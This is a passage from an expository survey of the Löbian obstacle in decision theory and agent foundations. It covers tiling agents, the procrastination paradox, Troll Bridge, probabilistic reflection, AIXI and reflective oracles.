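The agent still never derives A from J(A), but its designers let it act as if it had, so they need their own reason to think this is safe. Weaver's reason is that if the original arithmetical theory is sound, the extended theory never proves a false arithmetical sentence A, nor that A is assertible, nor that J(A) is assertible, and so on. Consistency of the original theory alone is not enough. If that theory is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the extended theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, which permits the agent to do anything.

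A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve than an assistant, because the first agent must endorse every judgement the successor might make. Weaver's simplest answer is to let the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. If the successor has to act, Weaver uses an endless list of unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each greater than the next. The first agent may act if it can prove that doing so makes it assertible, κ₁ times over, that the goal is achieved. The successor must prove the same for its own actions, but only κ₂ times over, which is one fewer. The first agent makes up the difference by proving that its successor's theorems are assertible.

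No actual whole number can start an endless descent of this kind. The list is consistent only because any proof uses finitely many of its axioms, and a large enough κ₁ satisfies any finite number of them. Weaver assumes that his theorems carry over to this larger system but doesn't prove it.

### The procrastination paradox

These repairs may give the agent too little trust in its successors, but Fallenstein and Soares show that complete trust causes a failure of its own. Their agent's only goal is for somebody to press a certain button, no matter when. Each day it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice the next day with the same code. It presses by default and waits only if it has a proof that waiting is at least as good.

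Suppose the agent reasons in T and may also use the soundness schema for T. On Monday it argues:

1. Tomorrow I will press the button unless I have a proof in T that somebody will press it even if I wait.
2. If I have such a proof, then what it proves is true.
3. Therefore somebody will press the button in either case, and I can wait today.

The agent waits, and on Tuesday its situation and code are the same, so it finds the same proof and waits again. It does this every day, and nobody ever presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares compare the agent to a person who always plans to do a piece of work later.

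Line 2 of the argument uses the soundness schema. An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot prove this schema, so the argument fails, and the agent falls back on the default and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. An agent with too little self-trust turns down good successors, but an agent with too much can approve a plan in which every successor leaves the work to the next. Fallenstein and Soares note that the informal argument requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning and does not depend on how the agent works. A version of the argument also affects an early attempt to replace proof with probability.

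The button also shows why a descending sequence cannot use the complete soundness schema at every step. Suppose the agent on day n reasons in Dₙ, and each Dₙ proves the whole schema for Dₙ₊₁. Then every agent can apply the three-line argument to the next one, so they all wait. But D₀ has proved that somebody will press the button after day 0, which is false. Such theories therefore cannot be sound, although they may be consistent.

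Fallenstein's restricted sequence avoids this because "somebody will press the button" does not have the right form. No calculation about a finite number of days could refute it, since somebody might still press the button later. Without a deadline, each agent relies on the next and none has to act. If the goal were to press the button by Friday, failure would show up on a definite day, and trust would be harmless. Friday's agent could not wait, so Thursday's agent could rely on it, and Wednesday's agent could rely on Thursday's.

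### The chocolate problem

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post by cousin_it, poses a smaller problem that makes it easier to compare repairs. A program X is either offered chocolate or shown the source code of another program Y and asked whether to accept Y as its successor. X should say yes to chocolate. It should also accept a wide range of successors, but every program in any chain of accepted successors must say yes to chocolate too.

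A program could refuse all successors or accept only exact copies of itself. Both rules are safe, but the first prevents any self-modification and the second rejects a copy with a single renamed variable. A more natural rule is to accept a successor Y if one can prove that Y is good. A program counts as good if every finite chain of accepted successors starting with it contains only programs that take the chocolate. A program is therefore good exactly if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors.

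Let N be the naive program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y if T proves that Y is good. Since N accepts Y exactly when □(Y is good), the statement "N is good" is equivalent to:

For every Y, □(Y is good) → Y is good.

One possible Y is a program R that refuses chocolate. "R is good" is plainly false, so for R the conditional amounts to □⊥ → ⊥, the statement that T is consistent. If T proved that N is good, it would also prove its own consistency, which a consistent T cannot do. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove that N is good, and N rejects itself.

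Suppose X instead accepts Y if T proves "if X is good, then Y is good". X then accepts itself, but it also accepts R. Let A be the statement "X accepts R". Good programs accept only good successors, so T proves that A implies "if X is good, then R is good". If A is provable, then T also proves "if X is good, then R is good", so X accepts R. T therefore proves □A → A, and by Löb's theorem it proves A.

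The post's own solution counts the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if T proves that, for every n, if X cannot lose within n steps, neither can Y. X accepts itself, since the condition is then trivial, and it accepts every program that T proves good. The previous argument no longer shows that X accepts R, because if X accepts Y and cannot lose within n steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose within n − 1 steps, and the condition requires n.

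### Payor's repair

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (May 2025) changes what the agent has to prove about its successor. Payor suspects that the naive program fails because it needs one proof, of some fixed length, that all future proofs of any length are trustworthy. He asks instead for a proof that whenever a new successor comes along, there will then be a proof that it is safe. This gives a new definition, which we can call well-founded trust in name only if we remember that it concerns proofs:

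A program X is trusted if it takes the chocolate and, for every Y that it accepts, □(Y is trusted).

The word "trusted" means no more than this. The definition refers to itself, but only inside the box, so the diagonal lemma can supply it. Payor's program P takes the chocolate and accepts Y if T proves that Y is trusted. The statement "P is trusted" is then equivalent to:

For every Y, □(Y is trusted) → □(Y is trusted).

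This is trivially true, so T proves it and P accepts itself. The naive program's version had no box on the right-hand side, so unlike P, it needed a step from "provable" to "true", which Löb's theorem blocked.

P also accepts N and every successor that N accepts. One commenter worried that different constructions of the self-referential definition might give programs that rejected one another, but withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the versions provably equivalent.

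Being trusted is slightly different from being good, but if T is sound, an outside observer can infer that a trusted program P is good by following its chain of successors. P takes the chocolate, and T proves that P's successor is trusted. Because T is sound, the successor is in fact trusted, so it takes the chocolate too, and so on down the chain. P cannot reason this way in T, so the designers have to supply the belief in T's soundness themselves, as they do with Weaver's rule for acting.

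Payor describes the repair as brittle and specific to the problem, and says someone proposed the idea 13 years earlier. The repair works because the successor searches for proofs where the definition has an extra box. Suppose a program Q accepts Y if T proves that there is a proof that Y is trusted. To accept Q, P would need a proof that □□(Y is trusted) implies □(Y is trusted) for every Y. For the chocolate-refusing R, this implication becomes □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, T could prove this only if it proved □⊥, its own inconsistency, which a sound T does not. So P rejects Q, although Q is safe if T is sound.

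Whether the repair works also depends on the kind of goal. In the button problem, the repair makes an agent trusted if it either presses the button or waits with a proof that tomorrow's agent is trusted. An agent that waits whenever it has such a proof is trivially trusted, so it always has the proof and never presses the button. The chocolate problem avoids this because any failure happens at a definite point in the chain.

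On his website, Payor says the result shows a proof-based agent that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions. He is also working on models of proof in which Löb's theorem does not hold.

### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers and game theorists often model agents using axioms for knowledge and belief, without mentioning formal proof. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) argues that Löb's theorem causes problems for the most popular axioms as soon as the agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge or beliefs.

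The proof of Löb's theorem needs only a self-referential sentence and the three derivability conditions, so it works whether the box means "provable" or "known". The standard logics of knowledge have counterparts to all three conditions: the agent knows every theorem, it knows the consequences of what it knows, and if it knows φ then it knows that it knows φ (positive introspection). These logics also include the Truth axiom, Kφ → φ, since nobody can know something false. Truth is the soundness schema for knowledge, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows every sentence, including the false ones.

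This affects S5, the most widely used logic of knowledge, and S4, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka preferred. S4 drops S5's negative introspection axiom, by which an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not, but keeps positive introspection, so it has the same problem. KD45, the standard logic of belief, has no Truth axiom, but it requires that the agent never believe a contradiction. Under KD45's rules, the agent then believes that its beliefs are consistent, and Löb's theorem implies that it believes a contradiction.

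Ahrenbach considers giving up Truth, but that would allow an agent to know falsehoods. He gives up both kinds of introspection instead. His two logics keep Truth and the consistency of belief, and each replaces introspection with a weaker link between belief and knowledge:

- Reasonable Belief: if the agent believes φ, it does not believe that it fails to know φ.
- Supported Belief: if the agent believes φ, it does not know that it fails to know φ.

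An agent of either kind can know something without knowing that it knows it, which seems realistic for people. Without positive introspection, the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails at the step that uses P3, and Ahrenbach gives a small model in which the theorem is false for belief.

However, "Löb-safe" here means only that the logic does not yield Löb's theorem. Other self-referential sentences can still lead to a contradiction. Let ψ be equivalent to "the agent does not know ψ". If the agent knew ψ, then by Truth ψ would hold, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know ψ, which means that ψ is true. This proves ψ, and the agent knows every theorem, so it knows ψ, which is a contradiction. The proof relies on Truth and on the agent knowing every theorem, but not on introspection. Ahrenbach's logics keep both of these principles, and he insists that realistic agents can reason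 about self-referential sentences, so his logics need some further restriction.

An agent that reasons by proof in PA also cannot adopt this repair. Ahrenbach can leave out positive introspection because he is choosing axioms for knowledge and belief. For provability in PA, the corresponding condition, P3, is a theorem, so the agent's designers cannot drop it.

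## Whether Löb's theorem binds an agent that uses probabilities

An agent that reasons with probabilities can keep positive introspection but allow for a small error, instead of giving it up entirely. This is enough to make the most direct probabilistic version of Löb's theorem false. The original theorem still applies to whatever the agent is certain of, and can still lead the agent into bad decisions.

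### Certainty behaves like proof

An agent does not escape Löb's theorem just by using probabilities. A Bayesian agent is coherent if it gives contradictions probability 0, tautologies probability 1 and equivalent sentences the same probability, and if its probability for φ is always the sum of its probabilities for "φ and χ" and "φ and not χ". As *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains, a coherent agent in effect spreads one unit of weight over all the logically possible worlds, and the probability of φ is the total weight of the worlds in which φ holds. If all the weight is on worlds that satisfy the axioms of T, every theorem of T gets probability 1.

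□φ can also mean "I give φ probability 1". A coherent agent is certain of everything that follows from its certainties. If it also knows this about itself, and can always tell exactly what it is certain of, then all three derivability conditions hold and Löb's proof works as before. Such an agent can be certain of "if I am certain of φ, then φ" only if it is already certain of φ. The laboratory parent would therefore gain nothing by replacing "the successor acts only on proofs" with "the successor acts only on certainties".

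Löb's theorem does not stop the agent from giving T's consistency a probability of 99%. But to trust a successor that acts on probabilities, the agent needs beliefs about those probabilities, for example that a recipe is about 95% likely to be safe if the successor gives it a 95% chance of being safe. When the successor is a copy of the agent, these are beliefs about the agent's own probabilities, and the agent needs a consistent way to hold them.

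### Accuracy to within any error

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a way to do this, which it called a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz, added a symbol for the agent's probability function to the language the agent reasons in. P(φ) is the probability the agent assigns to φ, and P('φ') is the agent's expression for that number.

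No coherent agent can have perfect knowledge of its own probabilities, in the sense that P(φ) lies strictly between a and b exactly when the agent is certain that it does. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P('G') is less than 1". If P(G) is less than 1, the agent is certain of that and therefore certain of G, so P(G) is 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, the agent is certain that P('G') is less than 1, so by the same principle P(G) is less than 1, which is also a contradiction.

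Christiano and his co-authors kept only one direction. For all fractions a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Under this principle, called probabilistic reflection, an agent that gives rain a probability of 0.7 is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it need not be certain that it is exactly 0.7. The principle also implies that the agent never suspects itself of a noticeable mistake about its own probabilities. If it gives even a one-in-a-million chance to its probability for rain lying between 0.2 and 0.4 inclusive, then the probability is in that range.

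The LessWrong post that introduced the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, illustrates it with the sentence W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the agent gives W a probability of 0.2, it is certain that this probability is below 0.3, and therefore certain that W is true, which contradicts the 0.2. If it gives W a probability of 0.4, it is certain that W is false, which contradicts the 0.4. The same reasoning rules out every value except exactly 0.3.

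If the agent assigns W a probability of 0.3, it is certain that this probability is between 0.2999 and 0.3001. It cannot tell whether the probability is above or below 0.3, because 0.3 is not strictly inside any interval that ends at 0.3. The agent assigns a 30% chance that the probability is slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is at or slightly above 0.3. W is true only in the first case, so 30% is the right probability for W.

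### A fixed point without an algorithm

This shows that the principle can hold for one awkward sentence, but the language contains infinitely many, and their probabilities depend on one another. Christiano and his co-authors used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that one function P can satisfy the principle for all of them.

For example, an agent that believes the sentence W has probability x, to within any margin of error above zero, must give W probability 1 if x is below 0.3 and probability 0 if x is above 0.3. If x is exactly 0.3, the agent can divide its belief between "slightly below" and "slightly above" however it likes, so it can give W any probability from 0 to 1. A graph of these probabilities against x has a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at 0.3 and a horizontal line at height 0. The agent is right about itself when the probability it gives W equals x, and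 the diagonal line of such points crosses the graph on the vertical drop. With perfect self-knowledge, the agent could only give W probability 0 at x = 0.3, since W would then be false. The graph would have no vertical drop, and the diagonal would pass through the gap.

The full proof does the same for all sentences at once. It matches each coherent function P with the set of coherent functions that are certain of every true statement of the form "P('φ') lies strictly between a and b". If these sets are convex and not empty, and the matching has no gaps of the kind just described, Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some P belongs to its own set and is therefore accurate about its own probabilities.

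The theorem guarantees that such a P exists but gives no method for finding it, and no program can compute one even roughly. If a program could estimate the probability of any sentence to within 0.1, checking whether each estimate was above 0.5 would separate the sentences PA proves from those it refutes. Logicians have proved that no algorithm can do this. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* describes a procedure whose estimates converge, although its author calls the method technical rather than fundamental.

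### The step at which Löb's proof breaks

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong first tried to repeat Löb's proof with "has a high probability" in place of "is provable". He relaxed the third derivability condition to allow a small error. If A has a probability of at least 0.96, the system is nearly certain that A's probability is at least 0.95, but may not be nearly certain that A's probability is at least 0.96.

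Suppose the system proves "if P('Q') is at least 0.9, then Q". A probabilistic Löb's theorem would let us conclude that it proves Q. The argument starts well:

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L equivalent to "if P('L') is at least 0.95, then Q".
2. Suppose that P('L') is at least 0.96. Then the conditional in line 1 also has a probability of about 0.96 or more.
3. By the relaxed condition, the system is nearly certain that P('L') is at least 0.95, which is the first half of that conditional.
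4. So Q has a probability of nearly 0.96, which is above 0.9, and by assumption Q is true.
5. The system has therefore proved "if P('L') is at least 0.96, then Q".

In the original proof, the line corresponding to line 5 was the right-hand side of the self-referential equivalence, so the self-referential sentence followed immediately. Here L is equivalent to a slightly stronger statement than line 5, with 0.95 in place of 0.96. L does not follow from line 5, because line 5 does not cover the case where L's probability is between 0.95 and 0.96. Replacing 0.96 with 0.951 or 0.9501 narrows the gap, but closing it requires the two numbers to be equal, which the relaxed condition does not allow.

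The failure of one proof does not show that the theorem is false. A commenter asked Armstrong whether some other proof might succeed, but he also had a counterexample. Let F be the contradiction 0 = 1. The system proves that F is false, so it can prove that "not F" has a probability of at least 0.99. If it also knows that the probabilities of F and "not F" add up to 1, it proves that F has a probability of at most 0.01. The statement "P('F') is at least 0.5" is therefore one that the system can refute, and a false statement implies anything. So the system proves:

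If P('F') is at least 0.5, then F.

A probabilistic Löb's theorem would imply that the system proves 0 = 1. The system also proves 0 ≠ 1, so if it is consistent, the theorem is false. The existence proof shows that consistent systems of this kind are possible. The counterexample does not use the relaxed third condition, and it works for any threshold above zero, not just 0.5.

The probabilistic system can refute "0 = 1 has a probability of at least 0.5", because its information about its own probabilities is accurate enough to rule that out. PA cannot refute the corresponding statement, "0 = 1 is provable", since that would amount to proving its own consistency.

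Armstrong left open whether a version of the theorem holds for the weakest threshold, "if P('A') is greater than 0, then A". He doubted this would matter much. An agent that knows its probabilities only approximately can rarely rule out a tiny positive probability, so anything that follows from having one is likely to be true anyway.

The loss of Löb's theorem also leaves some questions open, such as what probability to give a sentence H that is equivalent to "P('H') is at least 0.9", a probabilistic counterpart of Henkin's sentence. Reflection rules out every value except 0, 0.9 and 1, but does not determine which of these is correct. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to prove a probabilistic Löb's theorem that would settle such sentences. *How to express self-referential probability* instead gives some self-referential sentences only a range of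 probabilities.

Armstrong's argument removes a reason to think that probabilistic agents could never trust their successors, but it does not show that any particular agent would approve a successor. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* warned that resolving the obstacle would require a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* left open what decision rule such an agent should follow. Demski and colleagues wrote that Armstrong provided no positive tiling result, and they set out to sketch some for agents that maximise expected utility.

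### What the agent cannot believe about itself

Even if one could build an agent with probabilistic reflection, it could not fully appreciate its own accuracy. The sentence G from before is equivalent to "P('G') is less than 1". Under the weaker principle, the agent gives G probability 1, because any lower value would make it certain of G. Now suppose the agent thinks it possible that it is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle. By the same reasoning, it can infer that P('G') would then be 1, which would make G false. It therefore thinks it possible that G is false, which contradicts its certainty that G is true.

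So reflection can be true of the agent, but the agent cannot assign positive probability to its coherence and the general principle together. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a result of this kind. An agent that starts at zero can never gain confidence by updating, whatever it observes. This defeats the hope that an agent could start with a small probability that its reflection principle was true and become more confident from there. A reasoner in PA can at least leave open whether PA is sound.

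G also makes the agent certain that P('G') is less than 1, and that it is greater than 0.9, 0.99 and so on for every fraction below 1. No ordinary number satisfies all these conditions. But nonstandard models of arithmetic satisfy the axioms of PA and contain extra, infinitely large numbers after 0, 1, 2 and the rest. Dividing 1 by one of these and subtracting the result from 1 gives a number that satisfies all the conditions. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* presents Fallenstein's proof that a coherent, reflective agent gives probability zero to the worlds that contain only the ordinary numbers.

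The proof assumes countable additivity, the rule that if each statement in an infinite list has probability 1, then so does the claim that they are all true. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* drops this rule and constructs an assignment of probabilities that covers only worlds with ordinary numbers and still satisfies a version of reflection. For each fraction below 1, the agent can then be certain that P('G') exceeds it, without being certain that P('G') exceeds all of them.

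### The button again

These infinitely large numbers matter when the agent has no deadline. In the procrastination paradox, each day's agent relies on the next day's agent to press a button, and none of them presses it. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports that Christiano's logic also allows this failure, and derives the same failure for a related model of agents that reason about their own probabilities.

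Suppose that each day's agent must press the button if it gives a probability below 1 to somebody pressing it after today, and may otherwise do as it likes. If the probability of a press on day 5 or later were below 1, the probability of a press on day 6 or later would also be below 1, because any press on day 6 or later is also a press on day 5 or later. The agent on day 5 would then have to press the button, which would make the probability of a press on day 5 or later equal to 1, a contradiction. The same reasoning works for any day, so every agent is certain that somebody will press the button on its own day or later. No agent has to press it, and these beliefs are consistent with a world where nobody ever does.

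In systems of logic, such beliefs can be consistent because they have nonstandard models, in which the button gets pressed on a day whose number is infinitely large. In a write-up from a December 2013 workshop, Yudkowsky describes a "Procrastination Theorem" by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, all of the theories have only nonstandard models.

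Commenters on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* disagreed about how serious this was. One found it hard to worry about infinite decision problems, on which many systems of reasoning fail. Fallenstein suggested restricting the agent's goals so that sufficiently late actions make little difference. That restriction would rule out the button as described, since a press in a thousand years counts for as much as a press today. It would also require the agent to value a very long but finite future for civilisation nearly as much as an endless one, and it is unclear whether we would want that.

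### Spurious proofs

The other difficulty arises when an agent uses proofs about itself to compare its options. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that traditional models of rational action put the agent outside its environment and give it a known function from actions to results. An agent inside its environment has no such function. It can instead try to prove statements of the form "if I take this action, I get that result", but some of these are true only because the agent will not take the action.

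Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note. It takes the five if it can prove S, "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". Otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose also that S is provable (□S). Then the agent takes the five and gets 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten and a conditional is true when its "if" clause is false. The agent's theory can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □S → S and, by Löb's theorem, S. The agent therefore takes the five. Nothing it has proved is false, but the proof of S is called spurious because the agent's reason for rejecting the ten depends entirely on the fact that it will reject the ten.

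Probabilistic reflection does not prevent the same kind of mistake. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* considers a sentence like W with 10% in place of 30%, so that the agent gives it a probability of 0.1. Option A pays 10 if the sentence is false and nothing if it is true, so it is worth 9. Option B pays 5. The commenter argues that a coherent, reflective agent can be certain that it will choose B and also believe that if it chose A, the sentence would probably be true. The agent then values A at less than 5, so it chooses B and never finds out that it was wrong. The reflection principle allows this because it does not constrain beliefs conditional on an action that the agent gives probability zero.

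One remedy is the "chicken rule", which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. A consistent agent can then never prove in advance that it will reject an option, which blocks the spurious proof about the ten-dollar note.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised Troll Bridge, a problem in which Löb's theorem causes trouble even for agents that follow the chicken rule. An agent wants to cross a river, either by a bridge or by wading through the stream. A troll under the bridge blows it up if and only if the agent crosses for a bad reason. The agent gets 10 for crossing the bridge safely, 0 for wading, and −10 if the bridge blows up. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. As far as anyone knows, PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe.

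Let the agent cross only if it can prove in PA that crossing gives it 10. It reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves "if I cross, I get −10", and that I cross.
2. I cross only if PA also proves "if I cross, I get 10". PA can then prove that I cross, by checking that my search finds this proof.
3. So PA proves that I get both 10 and −10. It is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
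4. Therefore, if PA proves "if I cross, I get −10", then that statement is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, if I cross, I get −10.

The agent wades, which is defensible if it insists on proof, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent and the agent cannot prove that it is. The agent's certainty that the bridge would explode seems wrong, though one commenter thought the reasoning sane. The commenter argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, and so proved that it was consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do.

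An agent that weighs risks ought to do better. If it were 99% sure that its reasoning was reliable, the expected utility of crossing would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. In the probabilistic version, the agent gives probability 1 to anything its theory proves and 0 to anything it refutes. It chooses the action with the higher expected utility and wades if they tie. Because the expected utility of an action with probability 0 is undefined, the agent also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

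The agent now supposes that its theory proves "if I cross, I get −10", and that it crosses anyway. It would have expected −10 from crossing and 0 from wading, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule. In that case the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so the agent gives it probability 1 and wades.

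The agent is certain that the explosion would happen if it crossed, so it never weighs the 1% risk against the benefit. It would refuse to cross even if the loss from the explosion were only a millionth of a unit. Armstrong's counterexample does not apply here because it concerns the statement "φ has a high probability". The box in this argument means "provable", so the original theorem applies. The agent assigns probability 1 to anything proved, including this conclusion.

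The argument depends on details of the agent's program, such as what it does in a tie. But changing those details offers little protection, because one can change the troll to match. For example, if the agent crosses in a tie, one can use a troll that also blows up the bridge after ties.

Another objection is that no real agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs, but the argument only needs an agent that accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. A commenter replied that Löb's theorem no longer applies if "provable" means "discoverable by this agent's limited search". That is true of the theorem as Löb stated it, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited resources. A limited search is therefore not a general defence, although each design would need its own analysis.

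Suppose a chess player sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. She reflects that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves. She concludes that if she made the move, she would fail to deliver the mate, so she does not make it. Her general suspicion of such moves may be reasonable, but she treats the move as evidence that she is a poor player, then rejects it on that basis. The agent at the bridge makes a similar mistake when it treats crossing as evidence that its reasoning has failed, because the only thing wrong with crossing is that the agent would reject it.

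Dropping the chicken rule would remove this version of the problem but bring back the spurious proofs, which are much more common. A better solution would be a theory of what would happen if an agent took an action that it will not take, but no such theory is generally accepted. Troll Bridge is also highly artificial, and those who use it to test decision theories do not claim that such situations are likely.

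Exploring may not teach an agent that the bridge is safe, because crossing at random in order to learn also counts as a bad reason, so the troll can blow up the bridge on those occasions. Proponents of the problem claim that one kind of learning agent that also reasons logically could cross safely for a long time, then discover the Löbian proof and stop, but they omit the proof for this case. An agent that learns only from rewards, without proving anything about itself, could still cross if it initially expected a high enough reward from crossing.

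## Bayesian agents that model themselves, 2015 to 2026

An agent that learns only from observations and rewards, without proving anything about itself, has a different problem when its world contains the agent itself or others like it. A Bayesian agent can learn that a hypothesis is true only if its prior gives that hypothesis nonzero probability, and the standard ideal agents give zero probability to a world that contains a reasoner as powerful as themselves.

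### AIXI and the grain of truth

The best-known ideal Bayesian agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It treats its environment as an unknown program that takes in its actions and sends back observations and rewards. Its prior covers every such program and favours short ones. A program with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description gets about one in a million. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

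No computer can run AIXI, and this limits what AIXI can believe. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player is computable, a computable second player can run the first player's program to find out which side it will show, then show the other. The first player never learns to predict this opponent. So a player that can learn to predict every computable opponent is not itself computable, and its list of computable opponents leaves out any copy of itself.

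This is an instance of the grain of truth problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict one another if each player's prior gives some probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face.

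Small classes of strategies that contain their own Bayesian best responses are easy to find. Suppose that in each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. One such class consists of the strategies that cooperate until some round t or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A Bayesian who expects an opponent of this kind will cooperate until a defection seems imminent and then defect first, which is also a strategy in the class. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that if "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, is added to the class, the class no longer contains the best response.

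The Löbian obstacle is separate from AIXI's inability to model a world containing another AIXI. The laboratory parent can describe its successor's code exactly, and lacks only a way to conclude that a statement is true because the successor has proved it. AIXI doesn't use proofs, so it doesn't need that step. Its hypotheses don't include a world with another AIXI in it, so no amount of evidence could convince it that it lives in one. A stronger theory would help the parent for a few generations, but it wouldn't add the missing hypotheses to AIXI.

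### What a reflective oracle answers

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, dealt with this by giving the agent and everything in its environment the same extra power. An oracle, in computability theory, is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An oracle that says whether ordinary programs halt would not be enough, because it cannot in general predict machines that consult it. A reflective oracle takes questions about machines that may themselves consult the oracle:

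Is the probability that machine M returns 1 greater than p?

The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The last rule avoids the liar paradox. Suppose M asks the oracle whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, M would always return 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because M would then always return 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, M returns 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, and the rule allows a random answer in that case. Probabilistic reflection handles the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%" in much the same way, by leaving the agent unsure whether the probability it assigns is above or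 below 30%.

The oracle has some freedom with machines that may never halt. Suppose a machine returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5. Between those values, it can in effect divide the remaining 0.2 between the two results in any proportion.

An agent can use such an oracle to make a decision with a single question. In an example from Fallenstein and colleagues, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. Put these on a scale from 0 to 1, so that they are worth 1 and 0.75. Now define a machine E that works out what each action would lead to and returns 1 with this probability:

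(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2

Here the probability is (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375. The agent asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with probability greater than 0.5. The oracle returns no, so the agent takes action 0. The method still works if the environment contains other agents asking similar questions about this one, whereas simulating them would lead to an endless loop.

In Matching Pennies, two such agents each show heads half the time, and all the randomness comes from the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle produces it. The choice of oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the agents play.

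### Learning with a grain of truth

These agents know their environment and only have to decide what to do. Leike and colleagues extended the idea to agents that have to learn about their environment. They used the class of all environments that a machine with a reflective oracle can simulate. A Bayesian's weighted average of these environments is also in the class, and a machine with the oracle can carry out the best policy for any environment in it. A Bayesian agent with this prior therefore gives some probability to worlds that contain other Bayesian agents as powerful as itself, which AIXI cannot do.

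The original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues described a procedure that gives provisional answers to more and more questions with increasing precision, and backtracks when the answers become inconsistent. Its answer to each question converges, but no one can tell at any point how close the current answer is to the final one. No program can do much better, because a program that could compute a reflective oracle's answers to any desired precision would recreate the liar paradox.

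A grain of truth in the prior does not guarantee sensible behaviour. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players in Matching Pennies who do not know what game they are playing. One repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads and so loses two rounds out of three. Each has a "dogmatic" prior, which gives a high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from its current habit will lead to zero reward forever. The losing player's prior contains the truth and its behaviour is optimal given its beliefs, but it never tries anything else and so never finds out that it could do far better.

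The paper's remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes the agent explore enough to learn. Players that use Thompson sampling approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they don't initially know that other players exist.

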